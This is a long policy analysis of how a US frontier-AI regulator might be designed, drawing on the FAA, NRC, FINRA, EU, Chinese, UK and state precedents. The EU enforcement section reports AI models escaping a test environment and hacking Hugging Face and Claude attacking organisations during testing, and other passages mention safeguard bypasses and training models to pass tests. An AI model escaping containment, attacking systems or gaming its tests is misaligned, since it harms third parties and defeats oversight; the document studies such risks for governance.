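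### When the manufacturer does the checking

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a single administrator and certifies new aircraft designs. It has long let manufacturers' employees do part of that work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft and because the agency could never hire enough engineers. Under a system the FAA introduced in the 2000s, Boeing chose these employees itself. An FAA office of a few dozen people supervised the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

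Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 MAX to push the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False sensor readings set it off repeatedly on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA did not fully understand the change. International experts who reviewed the certification in 2019 found that the FAA had received information about the system in fragments. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials responsible for pilot training. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by a congressional investigation, 39% of the employees doing the FAA's work reported pressure that could compromise that work.

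This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. Manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation, and Congress passed a law encouraging it about three weeks before the first crash. But delegation had also coincided with a very good safety record at large US airlines. The FAA's main mistake was letting Boeing assess a new and critical system without knowing enough to check the assessment.

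In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who work on its behalf and to examine the most critical new features itself before delegating any work on them. The FAA still delegates some work. In September 2025 it again let Boeing issue final safety certificates for some finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a right it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022.

AI developers already do most of the testing of their own models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for an agency like the FAA that would have the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That power would do little good if the agency had to rely on the developer's description of what the model could do.

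### When the regulator is too cautious

Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe the opposite failure. Congress created the five-member commission in 1974, partly because its predecessor had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump complained that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The company NuScale spent more than $500 million developing a small reactor and preparing its application, then waited about six years for the NRC to certify the design, which it did in January 2023.

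Regulators have a reason to keep asking for more analysis, because they may face a public inquiry if they approve an unsafe reactor, while few people notice when a safe one is never built. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour for its reviews, so slow reviews cost them more.

The NRC's defenders reply that costs stopped more reactors than regulation did. The commission licensed 14 large reactors in the 2010s, and companies finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and billions of dollars over budget. NuScale's first project collapsed ten months after the NRC certified its design, when the expected price of the electricity rose. This reply is strong for large reactors but weaker for small companies, which may run out of money before they get a decision.

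Excessive caution is not capture unless the industry wanted it, and there is little sign that owners of existing reactors asked the NRC to keep out new ones. The commission has also faced the more familiar accusation of being too lenient with plant owners. In late 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection by about six weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

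Congress responded to the complaints about delay in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, which cut hourly fees for advanced reactors and told the NRC to consider efficiency and the benefits of nuclear power. In his May 2025 order, Trump set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and told the NRC to propose a complete revision of its rules by February 2026 and finish it by November 2026. In December 2025 the NRC completed its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in about 18 months, instead of the 27 it had scheduled.

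A deadline can cut wasted time, but it can also push reviewers to approve something they do not yet understand. That risk is greater if the president can punish delay. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner at the NRC, in June 2025.

The NRC is also a useful test of industry funding, because by law it recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates. The nuclear industry has still complained that the NRC is too strict, which suggests that such funding doesn't always make regulators lenient. Reactor owners cannot refuse to pay the NRC or choose another regulator, so the fees give them much less power than a customer would have.

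### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, not-for-profit self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. It writes rules for its members, inspects them and punishes violations, and the SEC supervises it. Membership is voluntary in theory, but most brokers could not do business without it. FINRA has about 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered representatives, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

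FINRA had operating revenue of $1.66 billion in 2025. About 60% came from regulatory fees, which depend on factors such as a firm's income and trading volume. Another 23% came from charges for services such as qualification exams, and 17% from contract work for other regulators. Fines are counted separately. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* explains that the operating budget assumes no income from fines and that staff pay does not depend on them, which removes one reason to punish firms unfairly.

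FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for public members, ten for the industry and one for the chief executive. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public members to outnumber industry members. It also bars public members from having a material business relationship with a broker, but not from having had one in the past. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* found that many public members had joined after long careers in the securities industry, and that few were known as advocates for investors. PIABA's members are lawyers who represent investors against brokers, so they have an interest in a stricter FINRA.

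FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days after publication to decide, but can extend this to up to 240 days. That is still much shorter than the 1,259 days estimated earlier for an ordinary federal rule on AI testing, although it excludes FINRA's drafting time. The SEC also examines FINRA's budget and reviews appeals from the firms and people FINRA punishes.

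Some evidence suggests that FINRA is lenient with its members. It brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from the year before, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). That year it also expelled one firm and gave its members $150 million in rebates. But the drop in cases could reflect better behaviour, and FINRA attributes the rebates to higher trading volume and industry revenue.

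*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) makes a more specific criticism of FINRA, which gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted" but did not use it on any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. Brad Bennett, once FINRA's head of enforcement, has also complained that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules.

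### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a similar body for the most capable AI models on 14 July 2026. It would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them as AI improves. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public.
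2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, working with federal agencies and national laboratories. It also checks whether the model tries to deceive people or get around its safeguards.
4. The developer works with the body on serious weaknesses found after release.
5. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

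The body would revise its tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help write them at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Hassabis also suggested that it could coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the danger became serious enough. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with an independent majority and said he hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

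The fifth step is the vaguest, because Hassabis set no date for compulsory testing and did not specify who would decide that the tests were good enough. The companies being tested would have a reason to say the tests were not ready. Kahn quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a clear plan for making the system compulsory. Making testing compulsory would probably require a new law under the major questions doctrine.

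The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could share a model a week before release and still follow the plan. Even a full 30 days would give outsiders little time to study a new kind of risk.

Several leaders of companies that would fund the body liked the idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported within a week that the Trump administration was considering such a regulator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would report to the SEC. Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had not moved forward.

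### The case for letting the industry pay

Industry money would help with staffing. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that a self-regulatory organisation could pay market wages because government salary limits would not apply to it. It responds to the objection about capture that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a supervised body would move some of this into a formal public process. That is a reasonable hope, but companies could use the public process and keep lobbying in private.

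Speed is another advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports a FINRA-style regulator for AI because ordinary federal rulemaking cannot keep up with frontier AI, though the same outlet had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. A formal system also looks better than the government's recent improvisation. In June 2026 the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure.

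A shared body could also solve a problem that no developer can solve alone. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and competitors that agree to delay their models may be breaking competition law. This collective action problem is central to a Lawfare article's argument for supervised self-regulation.

### Two sets of objections

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body like FINRA could work but that its design needs to be much more specific. Two of them have held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

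They worry first about independence, and compare industry-funded testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds. A board with a public majority gives only partial protection, because its members' interests can change. They also worry about access. At present a developer can let outsiders test one model and refuse the next, so even an honest tester may see only what the company chooses to show.

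AI testing also creates a security problem that FINRA never had. A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its results would be too dangerous to publish. If intelligence agencies took charge of those results, the public might learn very little. Foreign governments may hesitate to trust an American body funded by American companies, and people worried about jobs or privacy may not trust one that tests only for hacking and weapons risks. Researchers also do not yet agree on how to measure the dangers, so passing a test may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

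Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work by who pays for it. Money from outside the industry would fund the standards that define a safe model. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment and software, and public-interest organisations would run the tests. Any agreement would tie a developer's funding to several years of access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This is more convincing than relying on the board alone, but someone outside the industry would have to fund the standards every year.

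The Cato Institute (2026) worries instead that private regulation gradually becomes government regulation. In the 1930s, Congress left stock exchanges largely in charge of their own members, with the SEC able to step in if needed. In 1975, after the exchanges had failed to stop some abuses, Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and punishments.

The Constitution also allows private bodies to help regulate, but public officials must keep the final say when the result binds people who have not agreed to it. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that blocked a model could put billions of dollars at stake, so courts would probably demand at least as much government review. That review would take away some of the speed that makes an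 industry-funded regulator attractive.

The Cato Institute therefore proposes several smaller bodies instead of one. A body testing for cyberattack risks could answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one testing for biological risks to the health department. Private experts would set standards and run tests, while a public agency would decide whether to fine a company or stop a release. Separating these powers seems sensible, but dividing the work by subject is more awkward, because one general-purpose model can write malicious software and give advice on viruses, so it would need approval from several bodies. Developers might also look for ways to come under the most lenient one.

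Apart from both sets of objections, an industry-funded AI regulator would have the problem of depending on only a few firms. FINRA can risk offending a firm because it has about 3,200 of them. If six AI developers shared the cost of a regulator equally, each would provide 17% of its budget. At least while membership was voluntary, a developer could leave, and losing its share could force the regulator to dismiss staff. Congress could fix much of this by making the fees compulsory, which it could do before requiring developers to pass the tests.

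Self-regulation might also become an excuse for doing nothing else. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts that such a body could play a limited role but thinks it should never be the whole system. Steele also warns against locking in rules that benefit today's leading companies. Hassabis would exempt less capable models, which would protect most start-ups, but a start-up that caught up with the leading companies would face tests those companies had helped to write.

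### Who should choose and pay a private verifier?

Another option is to license several private evaluators, called independent verification organisations, and let them compete. The proposed FRONTIER Act also provides for them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues for a system in which government authorises and oversees private bodies, and a developer can choose to have one of them certify that it meets a high standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for that harm. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes such verifiers.

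Competition between verifiers could help because nobody yet knows the best way to check an AI company. One verifier might test each model, while another might inspect the company's security and research. Ball prefers certifying companies to certifying individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and use some they never release. If a verifier's methods failed, the government could withdraw its licence more easily than it could replace the country's only regulator.

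But developers might choose the least demanding verifier, so Ball includes safeguards against this. They are especially important because of the legal protection, since a careless certificate would both mislead the public and take away a victim's chance to sue.

Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) gathered unusually direct evidence on this problem in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate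 results. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one helped. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous. Still, the experiment suggests that private checking can work if the company being checked does not control the checker. The table compares the arrangements by whether the company has that control.

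| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Can the company go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certification staff before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | Yes, by replacing them |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The company selling the bond | The same company | Yes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Congress | Nuclear companies, through compulsory fees | No |
| FINRA | Congress and the SEC | Member firms, through compulsory fees | Not in practice |
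| Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A central fund | No |
| AI auditors under the 2026 White House accord | Each AI company | Each AI company | Yes |

The last row describes the system that the largest US developers are now setting up. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

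In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from a requirement to use accredited firms, but the question is a good one. Congress faced it in 2002, after accountants approved false accounts at the energy company Enron. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect accounting firms and funded it through compulsory fees. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the board reduces the conflict of interest without removing it.

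An AI agency could go further and copy the Gujarat system. Developers would pay into a common fund, the agency would assign each one a verifier by lottery, and its own staff would repeat a sample of the tests. The lottery would work less well with a handful of developers than with hundreds of factories. Few people can test frontier models, and many of them have worked for one of these companies or might want to. The agency would have to exclude verifiers with recent ties to a developer, which could leave nobody qualified to test some models.

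## How have regulators outside the US federal government handled the same problem?

The European Union, China, the United Kingdom, California and New York have each given a public body some responsibility for AI. These bodies differ widely in speed and power.

| Body | Who decides | Time taken | Resulting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The European Commission, which the office belongs to | Five years and three months from the first proposal of the law to enforcement | Demand documents, test models, fine developers, order a model off the market |
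| Cyberspace Administration of China | The regulator, with six other government bodies | 126 days from published draft to rules in force | Assess services and suspend them |
| UK AI Security Institute | A government minister | About six months to set up; no binding rule | Test models if the developer agrees |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | A five-member board, by vote | 405 days from formal proposal to rules in force | Fine businesses that break its rules |
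| New York's AI office | The head of the state's financial regulator | About a year and a half from the legislature's vote to the start of the law | Collect safety reports and write rules |

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, set up the AI Office in January 2024 inside one of its own departments. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compares this design with a separate agency, which would leave the Commission less day-to-day control, and favors a mixture of the two.

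The AI Office has no board of its own. The Commission holds the power to fine developers. It has one member from each of the 27 EU countries and can decide by majority. Commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole. But commissioners also promote European industry and negotiate with Washington over trade. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). If the Commission wants a trade deal, it has a reason to go easy on American AI developers.

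Huq points out that governments can pass regulation down to local bodies or up to a transnational one. The EU's AI Act does both. The EU's AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI built for particular purposes, such as sorting job applications. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that if national authorities want information about a general-purpose model, they must ask the AI Office to get it.

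Many member states were late in setting up their part of this system. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. By mid-June, the authorities could be clearly identified in nine countries (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026).

The AI Office is also short of staff. In July 2026 it had 145 people, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares. The Commission had asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

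### A code written by outsiders

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not specifically cover general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for these models as they attracted more attention. All developers of these models must now document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

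The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Novelli and colleagues warned in 2024 that this threshold was going out of date because smaller models were becoming more capable. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects.

Thirteen independent experts turned these broad duties into a code of practice. They began drafting in September 2024 and took comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They finished on 10 July 2025, about two months late and 23 days before the duties took effect. Industry groups called the code too restrictive, while safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much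 to the companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

The safety advocates had a point, because the code lets each developer set its own standard for how much risk is acceptable. It does require developers to assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and to allow external evaluators.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the voluntary code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and can expect more requests for information.

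### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had four main powers over general-purpose models:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code and help from outside experts.
3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
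4. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission can also end a case by making a developer's promises legally binding. Developers can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. They do not need the AI Office's permission before releasing a model.

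Disclosures by two AI developers tested these powers almost immediately. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. People who work with developers can also report possible violations to the AI Office through a confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

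The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of the incidents.

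By early December, the EU was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Critics within the EU had already complained about the pace and resources of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

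The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the law covers this, and more staff would not settle the question.

### Why the EU postponed other duties

In the European Union, developers and users of "high-risk" AI, such as software for hiring or policing, were supposed to meet a long list of requirements from 2 August 2026. But European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says these late standards and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

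The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Legislators kept the duties for general-purpose models and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

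The change took 250 days from the Commission's proposal, which is quick for EU legislation. But companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money early, while those that had waited gained 16 months. The rules for general-purpose models were better protected against this kind of delay, because the AI Act let the Commission set common rules itself if the experts did not finish the code of practice in time.

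### China's rules on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China is both a government regulator of online content and the office of a Communist Party commission on internet policy. It published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. On 13 July, it and six other government bodies issued the final rules, which took effect on 15 August.

The regulator had already written rules on recommendation algorithms, which took about four months from draft to final text, and on deepfakes, which took about ten. Its rules on generative AI took three months, which was fast even for this regulator, and it made substantial changes to the draft in that time.

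| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Exempt if the developer does not serve the public in mainland China |
| Accuracy | Output had to be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers had to guarantee that data were accurate and objective | Providers must take effective steps to improve the data |
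| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Stop the output, correct the model and report the problem promptly |
| Users' identity | Providers had to collect users' real identities | The requirement was gone |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applied | Penalties under existing laws only |

Developers could not meet the draft's demand for true output, because nobody can fully prevent generative models from making factual errors. The final text gave developers duties they could carry out, but it kept the requirement that output reflect "core socialist values" and still required a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023 after getting approval. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

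US agencies often allow 30 or 60 days for comments, so China's month was not unusually short. China saved time after the comment period, whereas the earlier estimate for a US rule on cyberattack testing allowed 515 days just for answering comments and revising the text. The Chinese regulator published a short explanation of its final rules but not the comments it had received, so outsiders could not tell which companies had asked for which changes.

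Independent review is weaker too. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets a company challenge a penalty, but courts cannot hear a case against a ministry's rule itself. If the regulator refuses to register a chatbot because the chatbot gives accurate answers about a forbidden political subject, the developer is unlikely to persuade a court to reject the policy behind the refusal.

### The United Kingdom's testers

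The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million of initial funding. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers could create it without a new law. It offered technical staff up to £145,000 a year, much more than most civil servants earn.

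By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, though this had become harder. They needed about ten minutes to get one model to answer a range of dangerous questions about biology, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

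The institute can tell developers about such a weakness but cannot order them to fix it or delay the release. It also depends on them for access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had not yet let the institute test their models before release, although they had supported the idea at an international summit five months earlier. Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

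The lack of legal power may have helped with access, because companies risk less by showing flaws to someone who cannot punish them. But this access depends on companies being willing to provide it, and the most careless developers have the least reason to cooperate.

Britain's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, but it had kept the institute that its Conservative predecessors created. The American testing body also survived a change of government without a law of its own, but in a much weaker state. Ministers' support and money explain the difference more than legal form does.

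### California's board and New York's office

California's voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in November 2020 and told it to write rules on many subjects, including automated decisions, by 1 July 2022. The governor appoints two of the five board members, including the chair. The attorney general, a state Senate committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each.

The agency first asked for comments in September 2021 but did not formally propose its rules on automated decisions until 22 November 2024. The board unanimously adopted a revised version in July 2025, and the state office that reviews regulations approved it two months later. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements on automated decisions.

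These requirements apply to software that makes important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. Businesses must tell people about the software, explain how it works on request and often let them opt out. Early drafts also covered software that only helped a person decide, and some targeted advertising. The board removed both after strong opposition from businesses and after Governor Gavin Newsom urged it to limit the rules.

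Disagreement on the board caused some of the delay. Alastair Mactaggart, who had financed the campaign to create the agency, voted against the formal proposal because he thought it went too far. But the agency also had to hire its first staff and write other privacy rules. It spent more than three years preparing the proposal and about ten months taking it from publication to final approval, so a single administrator would probably still have needed several years.

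California's legislature moved much faster on frontier models by writing the duties into a law, so no board had to write a rule first. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect 94 days later. Large frontier developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

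New York's RAISE Act is a similar law that also creates a specialised office. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the federal government overrides it first. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

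The new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers under a single superintendent. It can write rules and must report on AI safety every year, and large developers will pay its costs. This should let New York avoid some of the start-up delay that California's privacy agency had. But the office will not be able to block a model. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they removed the ban to get the governor's agreement.

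### What could a US federal agency copy?

Congress cannot respond to *Trump v. Slaughter* by copying the way California chooses its board. Whoever appoints a California board member can dismiss that person at any time, so the members have no removal protection. But the governor appoints only two of the five and cannot take over the board by firing the rest. The original Federal Election Commission had members chosen by congressional leaders, and in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* that people chosen this way could not enforce federal law.

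The US would also have trouble copying the EU's way of updating its threshold for systemic risk, which lets either the European Parliament or the Council stop a change by objecting. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled that one house of Congress could not cancel an executive decision by itself. Congress could still let an AI agency change the threshold, but to block a change, legislators would need to pass a resolution through both houses and get the president's signature or override a veto.

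A US agency with similar powers would not have the Commission's protection from national governments either, because the president can now dismiss the agency's leaders. Much of China's speed depends on limits to court review that US law does not allow. A federal rule requiring chatbots to promote official political values would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

A US agency could copy Britain's testing body without a constitutional change. It would need enough money to pay specialists well, and Congress could give it a legal right to examine models before release. Britain has found it hard to pass such a law, even though its government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons. An American president often faces a Congress led by the other party, so it would be risky to start with voluntary testing and count on a later law to make it compulsory.

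New York's use of an existing agency and the fallback in the EU's AI Act would both work at the federal level. Congress could require developers to follow a technical standard from a fixed date, and order the agency to write temporary requirements if the standard was late. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents suggest that Congress could also expressly cover internal use and testing. If the law covered models only after their public release, an agency could have the staff and legal power to act but no authority over a model that escaped during a test.

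## What could the AI regulators now proposed in the United States do?

Members of Congress made several proposals to regulate frontier AI in 2026, most of which would put an official inside an existing department in charge. The most detailed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary alone order a company to stop using a dangerous model. None had become law by early December, so the federal government still relied on promises that AI companies had made to the White House.

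### A new agency or an existing one?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) under President Obama, argued for a new agency in *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation* (2023). He accepted that existing regulators can act on AI in their own fields, but said Congress designed their powers and procedures for slower industries. He wanted the new agency to have its own experts and more flexible methods.

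Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, has called for a specialised regulator of digital platforms since 2019. It argues that a large platform raises questions about competition, privacy and speech, and that no existing agency can deal with all of them. It supported a bill from Senator Michael Bennet that would have created a five-member commission to regulate digital platforms.

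The Special Competitive Studies Project compared options for where to place an AI regulator in a memo. It prefers to strengthen existing regulators first and to consider a central authority for whatever they cannot cover. Regulators of cars or medical devices already know how those products injure people, and they have inspectors and legal powers they can use now.

These arguments are about different problems. The Food and Drug Administration is better placed than a new AI agency to judge whether software reads brain scans safely. But no existing regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model before a company builds a product with it, even if the model could help someone attack a power station. That gap is a good reason to have a specialised body examine frontier models, but not to have it regulate every use of AI.

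A new office in an existing department can use the department's lawyers and buildings, but it also has to accommodate the department's other aims. The Commerce Department promotes American business and exports, so its secretary would have to weigh the danger of a model against the success of the company that made it. Bank regulators had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis.

### What each proposal would create

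Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the first version of their plan in June 2026 as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have written the government's testing centre, then called CAISI, into law. The Commerce Secretary would have had 60 days to establish the centre and three more months to appoint a director. The centre would have tested American and foreign models and written voluntary standards. The draft would also have required developers to publish safety information and hire licensed verifiers, but both requirements would have ended after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

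Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. They replaced the testing centre with a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and added a section on emergency orders. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported the same day that a rival bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would give a similar emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. Anthropic later proposed its own law, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes as making the Commerce Department, in effect, the only agency that could stop a model.

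Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports. It would also provide for civil penalties, and for emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text.

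Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a separate Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Constitution would require the president to nominate its secretary and the Senate to confirm the choice. The secretary would have a stronger position in budget disputes than the head of an office inside the Commerce Department, but the president could dismiss either just as easily. A new department could take staff from existing agencies. The Department of Homeland Security opened in early 2003, about two months after President Bush signed the law creating it, and took most of its staff from 22 existing agencies. However, the government has far fewer AI specialists to transfer than it had staff to transfer to Homeland Security.

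The law professor Cass Sunstein proposed a commission instead, in a plan he calls tentative. He prefers five members because a group deliberates more and hears more points of view. The commission could investigate companies, require regular reports from them, impose fines and write rules after weighing costs and benefits. It might have to publish a report on AI's dangers within 90 days of being created. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

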